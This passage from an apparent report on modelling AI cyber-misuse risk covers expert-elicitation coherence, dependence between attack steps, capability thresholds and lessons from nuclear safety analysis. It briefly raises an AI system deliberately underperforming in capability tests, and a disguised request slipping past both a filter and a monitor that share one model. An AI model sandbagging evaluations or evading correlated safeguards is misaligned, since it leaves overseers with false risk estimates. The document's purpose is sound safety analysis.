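| Least squares on probabilities | 9.4% | 1.1% | 4.4% |
| Least squares on log-odds | 7.9% | 1.8% | 4.3% |

The two repairs give almost the same overall risk but different risks with the capability. If a developer tolerated a risk of at most 9 per cent, the capability would exceed the limit after one repair but not the other. Modellers should therefore choose the measure before they see the answers. Log-odds are better when the probabilities are small.

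Squared distance has one theoretical advantage. De Finetti proved that using it to repair incoherent unconditional probabilities always reduces their total squared error, whatever happens. This total is a standard score for forecasts, with an event counted as 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not. Suppose a forecaster gives rain a 60 per cent chance and a dry day 30 per cent, and least squares changes these to 65 and 35. The total falls from 0.25 to 0.245 if it rains and from 0.85 to 0.845 if it stays dry. But the gain may be tiny, and the score differs little between a forecast risk of 1 per cent and one of 2 per cent, though that difference may decide a threshold.

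Experts may also be surer of some answers than others. Lindley and colleagues asked a man for the probabilities of five possible causes of his own death, and his answers added up to 83 per cent. To bring the total to 100 per cent, plain least squares adds 3.4 points to each answer, while the log-odds version adds between 1 and 6. The researchers also asked him for a range around each answer, so that they could change the least certain ones most.

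Combining experts' answers can produce inconsistencies even if each expert is coherent. Suppose one expert puts the chance that the capability exists at 20 per cent and the chance of harm if it does at 30 per cent, while another puts them at 80 and 10 per cent. Both put the chance of harm without the capability at 5 per cent. Their overall risks are 10 and 9 per cent, which average 9.5 per cent. But averaging their answers to each question before calculating the overall risk gives 12.5 per cent.

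In 2006, Daniel Osherson and Moshe Vardi proposed finding the coherent set of probabilities closest to all the experts' answers taken together. In *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts* (2008), Predd, Osherson and colleagues point out that simple averaging needs every expert to be coherent and to answer every question. Neither is likely in AI risk modelling, where a security specialist may prefer not to guess what a future model will be able to do.

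### Returning the conflict to the expert

Least squares treats a conflict between answers as random error, but the expert may have had different things in mind for different questions. In the worked example, the expert might have based the 3 per cent on past attacks, from before any model had the capability. The right repair would then be to replace 3 per cent with 5.2 per cent and leave the other answers unchanged. Only the expert can tell the modeller whether the 3 per cent was based on past attacks.

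Brown and Lindley describe a similar case involving values instead of probabilities. A US official was weighing the possible harms of nuclear waste. He considered one death as bad as 20 cases of sterility, and the birth of one child with a disability as bad as two deaths. These answers imply that one such birth is as bad as 40 cases of sterility, but when asked directly he said 1.1 cases. He had been thinking about population growth when he compared sterility with death, and about personal anguish when he compared sterility with disability. Once he saw this, he took both into account in every comparison and resolved the conflict fairly easily. Applying least squares to his original answers would have produced a compromise between judgments based on different considerations.

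Decision analysts commonly leave it to the expert to repair inconsistent answers. Brown and Lindley do not object in principle, but note that this does not explain why the revised answers are better than the old ones. An expert in a hurry may change whichever number is easiest to change, and a company may press experts to resolve every conflict in favour of the lower risk estimate. Outsiders can more easily check a repair made by calculation, and Lindley and colleagues add that calculation draws attention to the information a good repair needs, such as how sure the expert is of each answer.

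The two methods work well together. The second private round of the IDEA protocol is a good time to show experts where their own answers conflict and ask them to explain. Modellers can then repair any remaining conflicts by calculation, and publish the original answers so that readers can see how much the repair changed the threshold.

### Giving coherent experts more weight

Coherence may also indicate which experts to trust. *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* (Karvetski, Olson and colleagues, 2013) tested this with data from two studies. The researchers asked forecasters for extra probabilities related to each question, used these to make each person's answers coherent, and gave more weight to people whose original answers were more coherent. This improved on a simple average by up to 30 per cent. *Improving expert judgment by coherence weighting* (Olson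 and Karvetski, 2013) measured coherence with only two additional judgements for each probability of interest.

The approach also works on a large scale. In *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment*, Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2011) used nearly half a million estimates from about 16,000 people on the 2008 US presidential election. Repairing the estimates with people weighted by their likely credibility gave significantly more accurate forecasts than repairing them without weights.

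Unlike Cooke's method, coherence weighting does not need calibration questions. But the evidence for it comes from questions whose outcomes researchers could check, such as who won an election. In AI risk, coherence might mostly reflect arithmetic skill. A specialist who understands attacks well but multiplies badly could lose weight to a numerate colleague who knows little about them.

Coherence scores also depend on which questions are asked. Someone who answers 50 per cent to everything appears coherent when asked about an event and its opposite, but not when asked about three outcomes of which exactly one must happen. Karvetski and colleagues found that their method can help with people who say 50 per cent when they mean "I don't know".

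### Consistency tests of language models

Researchers can ask a language model far more redundant questions than a human expert would tolerate. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) applied ten checks to forecasters built from eight models, most of which answered 5,000 sets of related questions. They measured inconsistency by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the answers. A set failed if its answers were at least as inconsistent as giving 50 per cent to an event and 60 per cent to its opposite. On questions from prediction markets, OpenAI's o1-mini failed the total-probability check 47 per cent of the time and the product-rule check 41 per cent of the time.

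More consistent forecasters also tended to be more accurate. For the product rule, the correlation between inconsistency and forecasting error was 0.92 on prediction-market questions and 0.71 on questions drawn from news articles. For total probability, the check that catches the conflict in the worked example, the correlations were 0.20 and −0.11, so results on that check are a poor guide to a forecaster's accuracy. Even the high correlations may arise partly because better models are both more consistent and more accurate. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's answers to make them more consistent, the model did better on the checks they had used, but its forecasts did not become reliably more accurate.

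Newer models still have trouble moving their probabilities consistently in one direction. *OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) gave five models a series of scenarios in which the evidence got steadily stronger, and in 27 to 47 per cent of cases the models' probabilities moved the wrong way at some point. This would be a serious fault in a model that had to estimate a risk curve over five capability levels. The same models rated two events together as more likely than one of them alone in at most 10 per cent of cases.

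Cho and Koshiyama also asked 16 models separately for the probabilities of success and failure in 60 everyday scenarios. For 14 models, the two probabilities added up to 104 to 117 per cent on average, which the researchers interpret as optimism. But exaggerating the chance of failure would raise the total just as much as exaggerating the chance of success, so the total alone cannot show optimism. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) found a similar fault in Jev, a model designed to give probabilities directly. Jev was more coherent than the general-purpose language model it was compared with, but its probabilities for three mutually exclusive outcomes still added up to 14 points too much.

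In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) tested whether seven more recent models' answers followed the law of total probability. Each question had an exact right answer and included a short set of records, such as how often several news sources had been right in the past. In separate conversations, the models estimated the probability of an event, the probability that a particular source was careful, and the probability of the event if that source was careful and if it was careless. The direct estimate of the event's probability differed from the one calculated from the other estimates by an average of only 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. Other models did worse, and some of their inconsistencies remained when Potash reworded the questions.

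When the two estimates differed by more than 0.5 in log-odds, as they do in the worked example (0.57), the direct answer was on average 2.2 to 4.8 times as far from the truth as when they nearly agreed. Some such relationship is inevitable, since two different answers to the same question cannot both be right. Large conflicts were a useful warning, but modellers could not tell from them which answer was wrong. In these cases the calculated answer was closer to the truth 64 per cent of the time for Gemini 3.8 Flash, but only 28 per cent of the time for Claude Haiku 5.5. Modellers therefore cannot assume that dividing a question into steps gives a better answer than asking it directly. This matters for Murray and colleagues, who also use language models as estimators.

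Agreement between answers is weaker evidence of accuracy than conflict is of error. Even when GPT-6.1 Sol's direct and calculated answers nearly matched, they were off from the truth by an average of 0.25 in log-odds, which is like answering 5 per cent when the truth is 4. Much larger errors can also pass every check. Suppose the expert in the worked example had put harm at 1 per cent with the capability, 0.2 per cent without it and 0.52 per cent overall. These answers are coherent, so if the true probabilities were all ten times higher, only a comparison with real events could reveal the error, not more redundant questions.

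## Capabilities and attack steps that rise together

Even accurate estimates can give the wrong risk if the modeller combines them incorrectly. At level 3 of the blackout example, experts gave criminals a 35 per cent chance of breaking in and then a 12 per cent chance of cutting the supply. Multiplying these gives an attempt a 4.2 per cent chance of success. This is correct only if the experts' 12 per cent estimate accounts for everything a successful break-in reveals, including how useful the AI system has turned out to be.

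*Expert judgement for dependence in probabilistic modelling* (Werner, Bedford and colleagues, 2017) treats dependence as a property of a person's beliefs, so two experts can disagree about whether learning the value of one quantity should change the estimate of another. In AI risk, dependence arises between the steps of one attack, between the capabilities of one AI system, and between attack scenarios that share a cause.

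### Two steps that share an unknown

Nobody can be sure how much a level 3 system would help real criminals. In this invented example, the experts think it is equally likely to help a lot or a little.

| How much the AI helps | Break-in succeeds | Supply cut, after a break-in | Both succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lot | 60% | 22% | 13.2% |
| A little | 10% | 2% | 0.2% |
| Average | 35% | 12% | 6.7% |

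The separate steps average 35 and 12 per cent, as the experts estimated, and these multiply to 4.2 per cent. But the chance that both steps succeed is 6.7 per cent, the average of the last column. Most successful break-ins happen when the AI helps a lot, so after a successful break-in, the probability that the AI helps a lot rises from 50 to 86 per cent (0.30/0.35). The chance of then cutting the supply is 0.86 × 22 + 0.14 × 2, or about 19 per cent instead of 12.

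Criminals make four attempts a year at this level, and the same uncertainty about how much the AI helps applies to all four. If it helps a lot, they succeed 4 × 0.132 = 0.528 times a year on average, which gives an annual risk of 41 per cent. If it helps a little, the annual risk is 0.8 per cent. The average of the two is 21 per cent, compared with 15 per cent in the original table.

A modeller who corrected the steps but treated the four attempts as unrelated would put the chance of at least one blackout in a year at 24 per cent, which is too high. Positive dependence makes it more likely that all of several events happen but less likely that at least one does, because the events cluster in the same cases. The expected number of blackouts is 0.268 a year whether or not the attempts are related, so a modeller applying a limit on expected loss needs to correct only the steps.

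The number of attempts may depend on the same unknown, how much the AI helps, since a more useful system should attract more criminals. If they make six attempts a year when the AI helps a lot and two when it helps a little, the average is still four, but the annual risk rises from 21 to 28 per cent. Murray and colleagues leave this link out of their models.

### Averaging experts before or after multiplying

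The same arithmetic applies when experts disagree. Suppose one expert is sure the AI helps a lot and another is sure it helps a little. Averaging their answers to each question and then multiplying gives 4.2 per cent, whereas multiplying each expert's answers first and then averaging gives 6.7 per cent. Someone who thinks the two experts are equally likely to be right should use the second figure.

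Averaging the experts' estimates separately at each step can also overstate the risk. This happened in the previous section, where one expert gave the higher chance that a capability existed and the other gave the higher chance of harm if it existed.

SaferAI's simulation avoids this problem by sampling one expert at a time. In each run, it picks an expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's distributions, and calculates the total risk. Over many runs, the results form a mixture of the experts' views of the whole attack.

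This preserves differences between experts but not the link between steps within one expert's uncertainty. An expert who is unsure which of the two cases is true might give a wide range for each step. The simulation draws from the two ranges separately, so it would pair a 60 per cent chance of breaking in with a 2 per cent chance of cutting the supply as often as with a 22 per cent chance, and the average would return to 4.2 per cent.

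### Thresholds for combinations of capabilities

Companies usually set a separate threshold for each capability. Murray and colleagues point out that a capability may be tolerable by itself but not combined with another. In the blackout example, capability A is skill at breaking into networks, and capability B is skill at operating the controls that cut the supply. The table shows the annual risk, based on the success probabilities from the five-level example and a constant two attempts a year.

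| | B at level 0 | B at level 1 | B at level 2 | B at level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A at level 0 | 0.4% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| A at level 1 | 0.5% | 0.7% | 1.4% | 2.8% |
| A at level 2 | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| A at level 3 | 1.4% | 2.1% | 4.1% | 8.1% |

With a limit of 1 per cent, a developer who varies A while keeping B at level 0 would set A's threshold at level 3, and one who varies B while keeping A at level 0 would set B's threshold at level 2. A system with A at level 2 and B at level 1 is below both thresholds, but its risk is 1.2 per cent. The limit is therefore a boundary across the table, with five combinations within it.

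A commitment could list those five combinations or, equivalently, require the product of the two success probabilities to stay below about 0.5 per cent. A company that wants a separate threshold for each capability has to rule out some tolerable combinations. If it allows both capabilities up to level 1, it rules out A at level 2 with B at level 0. If it allows A up to level 2 and keeps B at level 0, it rules out two other tolerable combinations.

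SaferAI's models can already produce such a table, because some of their factors depend on the benchmark Cybench and others on BountyBench, which tests AI systems on real software flaws. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* represented the state of the art in 2025 by combining a Cybench score from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a BountyBench score from OpenAI's Codex running the o3 model. Criminals can also combine systems, so a developer who tests only its own system would miss some risks. For example, a system with A at level 2 and B at level 0 would stop being tolerable once criminals could also use another company's system with B at level 1.

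### How closely benchmark scores move together

If A and B always rose together, every AI system would lie on the table's diagonal, and a single threshold would be enough. Studies of benchmark scores give some idea of how far systems are from the diagonal.

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many*, analysed a public leaderboard from 6 July 2026. The main results cover 96 configurations (each an AI model at a particular effort setting) with scores on all 12 benchmarks. Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79. Zhu then used factor analysis, a method for finding a few unobserved quantities that could explain why scores vary together. The first of three factors accounted for 74.5 per cent of the variation that the benchmarks shared.

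Other studies also find a dominant factor:

- *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) examined 156 models on ten benchmarks, and a single factor explained 75 per cent of the total variation.
- *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) puts the figure at 90 per cent, but for only 19 models and five benchmarks. The same study found almost no correlation (0.04) between a coding test and a test of difficult general knowledge.
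- Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, reviews two earlier studies, which found average correlations of 0.56 and 0.73.

Part of the correlation arises because newer models tend to be better at everything. When Zhu removed the trend over time, the first factor's share fell from 74.5 to 59.6 per cent. The size of this change is uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval from a 33-point fall to a 5-point rise. According to Zhu, when Kearns made a similar correction for model scale on an older leaderboard, the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

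Even with a correlation of 0.79, a model that is exactly average on one test has about a 5 per cent chance of scoring more than one standard deviation above average on the other, assuming the scores follow a bivariate normal distribution. Zhu also predicted models' scores on four benchmarks of professional and agentic work from their scores on the other benchmarks. A simple average of the other scores explained 77 per cent of the variation, and using three factors raised this to 81 per cent. The gain from three factors disappeared when Zhu used prediction methods based on decision trees, though these were less accurate overall.

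A modeller can reasonably assume that capabilities will be strongly correlated in future systems. For an existing system, evaluators should measure both capabilities rather than infer one from the other, because none of Zhu's 12 benchmarks was designed to measure skill at attacks, and a developer can train a model specially for one kind of task.

### Scenarios that share a cause

In reactor safety, a common-cause failure is an event that disables several safety systems at once. The equivalent in AI risk is under-elicitation, when testers fail to bring out everything a system can do. They may not have tried hard enough, or the system may have deliberately underperformed. Murray and colleagues assume their test results are accurate, but warn that under-elicitation would make all their risk models underestimate the risk. They expect the probability of under-elicitation to matter more than any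 other number in the models.

Suppose that ten attack scenarios each have a 1 per cent chance of happening in a year. If they are independent, there is a 9.6 per cent chance of at least one attack and a 0.01 per cent chance of three or more. Now suppose instead that there is a 10 per cent chance that testers have missed a dangerous capability, and that each scenario independently has a 10 per cent chance of happening if they have and no chance otherwise. Each scenario's overall chance is still 1 per cent, but the chance of at least one attack falls to 6.5 per cent, while the chance of three or more rises to 0.7 per cent, about 60 times as high.

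As the second section showed, adding up the scenarios' risks gives an upper bound on the chance of at least one attack, however the scenarios depend on each other. But the sum doesn't show how likely several attacks are to happen together. If three blackouts in a year would do much more than three times the damage of one, perhaps because repair crews and spare transformers run out, a regulator needs a separate limit on the chance of several attacks in the same year. To check whether that limit is met, modellers have to represent the cause that the scenarios share.

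### Conditional questions and common parents

The simplest remedy is to ask experts for the chance of success at each step given success at all the earlier ones. An expert who answers 19 per cent for the second step gives the modeller the correct result, 0.35 × 0.19 = 6.7 per cent. SaferAI takes this approach, asking for the chance of success at each step given a benchmark level and success at the previous step. If attackers cannot reach a step without passing all the earlier ones, success at the previous step implies success at every step before it.

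However, an expert may take "given that they have broken in" as a description of the stage the attackers have reached, rather than as evidence of how good their AI system is. The modeller could also ask, for example, "Does their getting this far change your view of how much the AI is helping?"

SaferAI's questions also treat each step as either a success or a failure. Intruders who get in unnoticed have better prospects than those who trigger an alarm, but both count as successes. Some attacks use the same tactic several times, for instance to move from one machine to the next, and later uses may be easier because the method has already worked. Experts must account for both effects in a single number.

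Another remedy is to give the steps a common parent. In the two-case example, the parent is a variable for how much the AI helps, with an arrow to each step. Experts estimate each step separately for each case, and the network calculates the 6.7 per cent. The common parent also shows why the steps are dependent, and it can have arrows to attempts, damage and other scenarios.

Adding a common parent means asking experts more questions. SaferAI's model of ransomware attacks on small businesses has ten factors and five capability levels, so each expert gives 50 estimates. A common parent with two states would require 100, plus five for the probability that the AI helps a lot at each level.

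Murray and colleagues are not entirely consistent about using common parents. In one passage they decide against them "for simplicity", while in another they say that common parents handle shared causes such as an attacker's skill. The networks in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* do share two parents, the benchmark scores. These account for the dependence that comes from not knowing how well a system will score, but not for uncertainty about how much a system with a given score would help criminals, which is the unknown in the two-case example. The paper suggests adding unobserved factors in future, partly so that several benchmarks can inform the same step.

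### Copulas, rank correlations and bounds

When a modeller expects quantities to be related but cannot name the cause, a copula can join their separately estimated distributions. It converts each quantity to a percentile of its own distribution and specifies how the percentiles vary together, leaving the original distributions unchanged. Clemen and Reilly (1999) recommend this approach because it needs only the separate distributions and a correlation for each pair, though it relies on experts to judge those correlations well.

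The correlation between two quantities does not determine how often their extreme values coincide. Under the commonly used normal copula, they coincide fairly rarely: with a rank correlation (a correlation between percentiles) of 0.5, if one quantity is in its top 1 per cent, the other has about a 14 per cent chance of being in its own top 1 per cent. Another copula, which makes the two percentiles identical half the time and unrelated the rest of the time, has the same rank correlation but gives a chance of about 50 per cent. The difference matters because attempts, success rates and damage are likely to all be unusually high in the worst years.

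Werner and colleagues describe a method from insurance for estimating this chance. Experts list the events that could make the first quantity extreme, then judge how likely each is to be the cause and how likely it is to make the second quantity extreme too. For example, if the number of attacks were extremely high, an expert might think there was a 70 per cent chance that the cause was a new AI agent and a 30 per cent chance that it was a war. If the agent had a 40 per cent chance of making the success rate extreme too, and the war 10 per cent, the estimate would be 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 31 per cent. The actuaries who tried the method found it easy.

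Non-parametric Bayesian networks combine copulas with the arrows of an ordinary network. The variables are continuous, and each arrow carries a rank correlation, conditional where necessary on the child's other parents. A child with five parents therefore needs five correlations and its own distribution, instead of a table with a row for every combination. Experts can answer questions such as "If the number of attempts turned out to be above your median, how likely is it that the success rate would be above your median too?" An answer of 50 per cent means that the two are independent. For a normal copula with correlation ρ, the answer should be:

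1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

An answer of 67 per cent therefore corresponds to a correlation of 0.5.

A modeller can also calculate the range of possible results without assuming anything about how the steps depend on each other. If one step succeeds 35 per cent of the time and the other 12 per cent, the chance that both succeed is between 0 and 12 per cent. That range is usually too wide to set a threshold. It narrows to between 4.2 and 12 per cent if the modeller assumes that success at one step never makes success at the next less likely.

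Such bounds can still settle some cases. If the figures in the five-level example were separate averages for each step, then under this assumption a single attempt at level 2 would succeed at least 20% × 6% = 1.2 per cent of the time, which exceeds the 1 per cent limit however strong the dependence is. At level 1, a single attempt could succeed between 0.36 and 3 per cent of the time, so the modeller needs more information to tell whether it exceeds the limit.

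### How well people judge dependence

In two experiments, *Assessing dependence* (Clemen, Fischer and Winkler, 2000) compared six ways of asking people about dependence between variables. Asking directly for a correlation gave the most accurate answers. People also found it easier than the alternatives, and their answers varied less and were not prone to mathematical inconsistency. Experience with the variables and training in the method helped somewhat.

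Conditional probabilities did worse. According to Werner and colleagues, they came fourth of the six for accuracy and were among the worst for coherence. Werner and colleagues also review another experiment, in which participants learned an invented relationship between three causes and an effect by watching a simulation. Participants then described the relationship more accurately using the strengths of a noisy-OR gate than using conditional probabilities.

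These results raise doubts about SaferAI's method, which depends on conditional probabilities, but they may not carry over to it. Clemen and colleagues tested business students on familiar pairs such as height and weight, or the prices of two shares. A question about whether intruders already inside a network can cut the power describes a sequence of events, which may be easier to imagine than a statistical association. On the other hand, nobody has seen many attacks by criminals with a level 3 AI system, so their chances of success may be harder to judge than the link between height and weight.

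Asking in more than one way is a sensible precaution. Clemen and colleagues found that averaging one person's answers from several methods can improve accuracy, and Winkler and Clemen (2004) found that adding experts also helps, though each additional method or expert helps less. Werner and colleagues describe a study in which people gave much better conditional probabilities when they had a table of joint probabilities to fill in.

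Correlations among three or more variables must be consistent with one another. If A and B have a correlation of 0.9, and so do B and C, the correlation between A and C must be at least 0.62. An expert who estimates each pair separately can easily violate such constraints. The conditional correlations in a non-parametric Bayesian network avoid this problem because each can take any value between −1 and 1, regardless of the others.

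### Which dependencies to model

In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson and colleagues write that modellers can rarely justify the usual assumption that parameters are independent. For example, a system that is good at creating malware is probably also good at helping it evade detection. A model with ten parameters has 45 pairs that could be dependent. Jackson and colleagues warn that modelling these links adds new parameters, which may be so uncertain that adding them defeats the purpose.

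As a compromise, the modeller can assume that the ten parameters are correlated only through a single common factor. The modeller estimates each parameter's correlation with the factor, and the correlation between any two parameters is the product of their correlations with it. This takes ten estimates instead of 45. The benchmark studies offer some support for using one factor for AI capabilities, but not for other parameters, such as the damage from an attack.

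Modellers should check whether dependence could change the threshold before modelling it. At level 1 of the blackout example, criminals make two attempts a year and break in 12 per cent of the time, and the experts gave them a 3 per cent chance of then cutting the supply. The annual risk stays within the 1 per cent limit if that chance is no more than 4.2 per cent. In the two-case example, dependence raised the corresponding figure by a factor of 1.6. The same factor here would raise the chance to 4.8 per cent and the annual risk to 1.1 per cent, so the threshold would fall from level 2 to level 1. The modeller should therefore go back to the experts about the dependence between these two steps before asking about any other pair.

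## What nuclear and aviation risk analysis learned

In the 1960s, nuclear engineers ran into the problem of linked failures, in which one cause disables several systems. The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then regulated reactors, hired a contractor to estimate the probability of a catastrophic accident. According to *WASH-1400*, an official history (Bartel 2016), the estimates ranged from one in 100 million to one in 10 million billion per year. At the lower figure, a reactor could run for about 700,000 times the age of the universe before such an accident. The AEC did not believe the estimates and attributed the error to linked failures.

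### Fault trees and event trees

In 1972 the AEC recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to try again. AEC adviser Stephen Hanauer had doubts, according to a history from the American Nuclear Society, and asked, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" The work took 60 people three years. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had replaced the AEC as regulator, published the *Reactor Safety Study* in 1975. Engineers usually call it WASH-1400.

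The study combined two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with a failure, such as a burst cooling pipe, and works forward through what happens next, such as whether the emergency cooling starts and whether the containment building holds. A fault tree starts with the failure of one system and works backward through AND and OR gates to broken valves, operators' mistakes and maintenance errors. If engineers have records for a system's parts, they can therefore estimate how often the whole system will fail, even if it never has.

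For example, suppose a pipe bursts once in 1,000 years, and a fault tree gives the emergency cooling a 1 per cent chance of failing when needed. The core then melts by this route once in 100,000 years. If the containment fails in a tenth of these cases, a large release of radioactivity happens once in a million years.

Rasmussen's team estimated the total probability of a core melt at one in 20,000 per reactor per year, and judged that this kind of estimate could be off by a factor of five either way. They then calculated the health effects for 140,000 combinations of release, weather and exposed population. An accident killing 1,000 or more people soon afterwards had a probability of one in 100 million per reactor per year. With 100 reactors, such an accident was about as likely as a meteor killing 1,000 people in a US city. The team left it to society to judge whether the risk was acceptable.

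### What the Lewis review accepted and rejected

Members of Congress complained that the study gave a misleading impression of certainty, so the NRC appointed seven reviewers under the physicist Harold Lewis. Their *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) called the method sound and recommended using it more widely. The reviewers were sure that the study's error bounds were "greatly understated", but they could not tell whether its core-melt figure was too high or too low. The study gave operators too little credit for improvising in an emergency, which made the risk look larger, and it treated failures with a shared cause poorly, which probably made the risk look smaller. Even a reply from the industry's side, Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, judged the error bounds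 too small by a factor of 13, although it also judged the mean risk to be most likely 12 times too high.

Lewis and colleagues accepted expert judgement as an input. They pointed out that racecourse betting odds are subjective probabilities and match the results remarkably well over the long run. Rasmussen's experts had also judged only individual steps, never the overall chance of a core melt. The reviewers asked for extra caution in judging events that nobody had experienced, such as a reactor's pressure vessel bursting.

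They were much harsher about a calculation for three neighbouring control rods, which stop the nuclear reaction. A single rod failed to work about once in 10,000 attempts. If rods fail independently, all three fail together with probability 10⁻¹². If instead one failure in a hundred affects all three, the probability is 10⁻⁶. Rasmussen's team did not know which was right, so they took the geometric mean:

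√(10⁻¹² × 10⁻⁶) = 10⁻⁹

Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this procedure "boggles the mind". By the law of total probability, an analyst should weight each model's estimate by the probability that the model is correct. If the two models are equally likely, the result is 5 × 10⁻⁷, which is 500 times higher than the procedure's result. The lower estimate hardly affects the weighted result, because even a 1 per cent chance that the second model is right gives 10⁻⁸.

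Rasmussen's team also made a mistake in analysing the March 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, which disabled safety systems that were supposed to be independent. Four relief valves stopped working after five and a half hours because they had run out of compressed air. The team treated this as a random breakdown with an average time to failure of five and a half hours, which implied a 63 per cent chance of an earlier failure. Lewis and colleagues noted that the same reasoning would give a car that does 250 miles on a full tank a fair chance of doing 500 on the next.

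In January 1979 the NRC responded with a policy statement, which its chairman sent to Congress (Hendrie, 1979). The NRC no longer regarded the study's figure for overall accident risk as reliable. Its staff could still use the estimates to compare designs or rank accident sequences, but not as the principal basis for any regulatory decision.

Ten weeks later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. US power reactors had run for roughly 400 reactor-years by then. The study's estimate implied about a 2 per cent chance of a core melt in that time, and the upper end of its range implied about 10 per cent. The accident therefore suggested that the estimate was too low but did not refute it. The accident was more consistent with the study's ranking of dangers. The study had identified small leaks of coolant, human error and disturbances that require a shutdown as major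 contributors to the risk, and all three played a part at Three Mile Island. Lewis and colleagues had complained six months earlier that the NRC's priorities did not reflect this finding.

### Common-cause failure and the beta-factor model

Engineers install duplicate pumps so that if one fails, the other still works. A common-cause failure disables both at once. At Three Mile Island, for example, a maintenance error had disabled the back-up cooling pumps.

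The simplest way to represent such failures is the beta-factor model. It assumes that a share β of each component's failures comes from a cause that disables the whole group, and that the rest are independent. If each of two pumps fails with probability p when needed, then approximately:

P(both fail) = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

Suppose that each pump's failure probability, p, is 1 per cent. With no shared cause, both pumps fail 0.01² of the time, or 100 times in a million. If a tenth of failures have a shared cause, that cause disables both pumps 0.1 × 0.01 of the time, or 1,000 times in a million, and separate failures coincide 0.009² of the time, or 81 times in a million. Both pumps then fail 1,081 times in a million, nearly 11 times as often as with no shared cause, and the shared cause accounts for 93 per cent of these cases.

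| Share of failures with a shared cause (β) | Both of two pumps fail, per million demands | All of three pumps fail, per million demands |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 |
| 1% | 198 | 101 |
| 10% | 1,081 | 1,001 |

Adding a third pump to a two-pump system makes it 100 times safer if failures are independent, but only 7 per cent safer if β, the share of a pump's failures that come from a cause common to all the pumps, is 10 per cent. In the second case, halving β would reduce the two-pump system's failures by almost half, so using a different kind of pump for one of the two, or having a different crew maintain it, is better than adding another identical pump.

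The model is crude for more than two components because it assumes that a shared cause always disables all of them. O'Connor and Mosleh, in *Extending the Alpha Factor Model*, describe a widely used alternative that uses failure records to estimate how often a shared cause disables two, three or more. The NRC and Idaho National Laboratory have warned that uncertainties in this kind of modelling can also exaggerate the potential for common-cause failure.

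The model also applies to safeguards on AI systems. Suppose that a filter on users' requests and a monitor on the system's answers each miss 1 per cent of harmful exchanges. A developer who multiplies these figures expects both to miss the same exchange once in 10,000. But if both tools rely on the same language model, which is a common parent in the terms of the previous section, a disguised request that gets past one may well get past the other. With a β of 10 per cent, about one harmful exchange in 900 gets past both.

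### From a tolerated harm to a limit on core damage

In 1986 the NRC decided how much harm from nuclear accidents it would tolerate. For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1 per cent of the risk of death from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be no more than 0.1 per cent of the risk from all other causes of cancer.

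Engineers cannot easily design a valve to meet a cancer target, so the NRC uses limits on two events inside the plant: damage to the reactor core, and a large release of radioactivity before people nearby can leave. A 2007 NRC staff study checked these limits against the health goals, using the probability that a nearby resident dies if the event happens. The table reproduces the calculation in round numbers.

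| | Prompt death | Death from cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Annual risk from other causes | 5 in 10,000 | 2 in 1,000 |
| Tolerated annual risk from the plant | 5 in 10 million | 2 in 1 million |
| Event inside the plant | Large early release | Core damage |
| Probability of death, given the event | 3% | 0.4% |
| Highest frequency that meets the goal | 1 in 60,000 years | 1 in 2,000 years |
| Limit the NRC uses | 1 in 100,000 years | 1 in 10,000 years |

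The highest event frequency that meets the goal is the tolerated annual risk from the plant divided by the probability of death given the event. A capability threshold is derived the same way, with a capability level in place of an event inside the plant. The NRC did not strictly follow this derivation, since it adopted the core-damage limit in 1990 and its staff published this check much later. The limit is also five times stricter than the cancer goal requires.

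The conditional probabilities came from one plant, Surry in Virginia, and depend on its containment, the weather and how fast people evacuate. If a town grows beside a reactor, meeting the same core-damage limit may no longer be enough to meet the health goal. A capability threshold would become outdated in the same way if defences against cyberattacks got worse.

Since 1998 the NRC has also used these measures to judge changes to existing plants. Its Regulatory Guide 1.174 treats an increase in core-damage frequency of less than one in a million a year as very small. The NRC will consider an increase of up to one in 100,000 a year if the plant's total stays below one in 10,000 a year. It normally does not accept larger increases. The guide applies both the limit on added risk and the limit on total risk to mean estimates.

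These figures do not decide the matter alone. An owner must also show that the plant keeps several independent layers of protection, maintains adequate safety margins, and complies with existing rules unless the NRC grants an exemption. The guide warns against treating the boundaries between its regions as sharp. Touzet and colleagues found that regulators or operators in all five sectors they examined, including finance and submarine operations, similarly combine probability estimates with fixed requirements that apply regardless of the estimates. For an AI developer, a fixed requirement might be never to rely on a single safeguard to keep users from getting instructions for a biological weapon.

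### When experts disagree about earthquakes

The NRC's next large study, NUREG-1150, covered five plants. After reviewers criticised the use of expert judgement in a first draft, the analysts adopted a more formal procedure. They trained experts to express their beliefs as probabilities, gave them time to prepare their own analyses, and had them present these to one another. An interviewer then elicited each expert's distribution in private, and the analysts averaged the distributions with equal weights. The NRC published a new draft in April 1989 and also had it peer-reviewed, because it expected the results to shape its policy on severe accidents.

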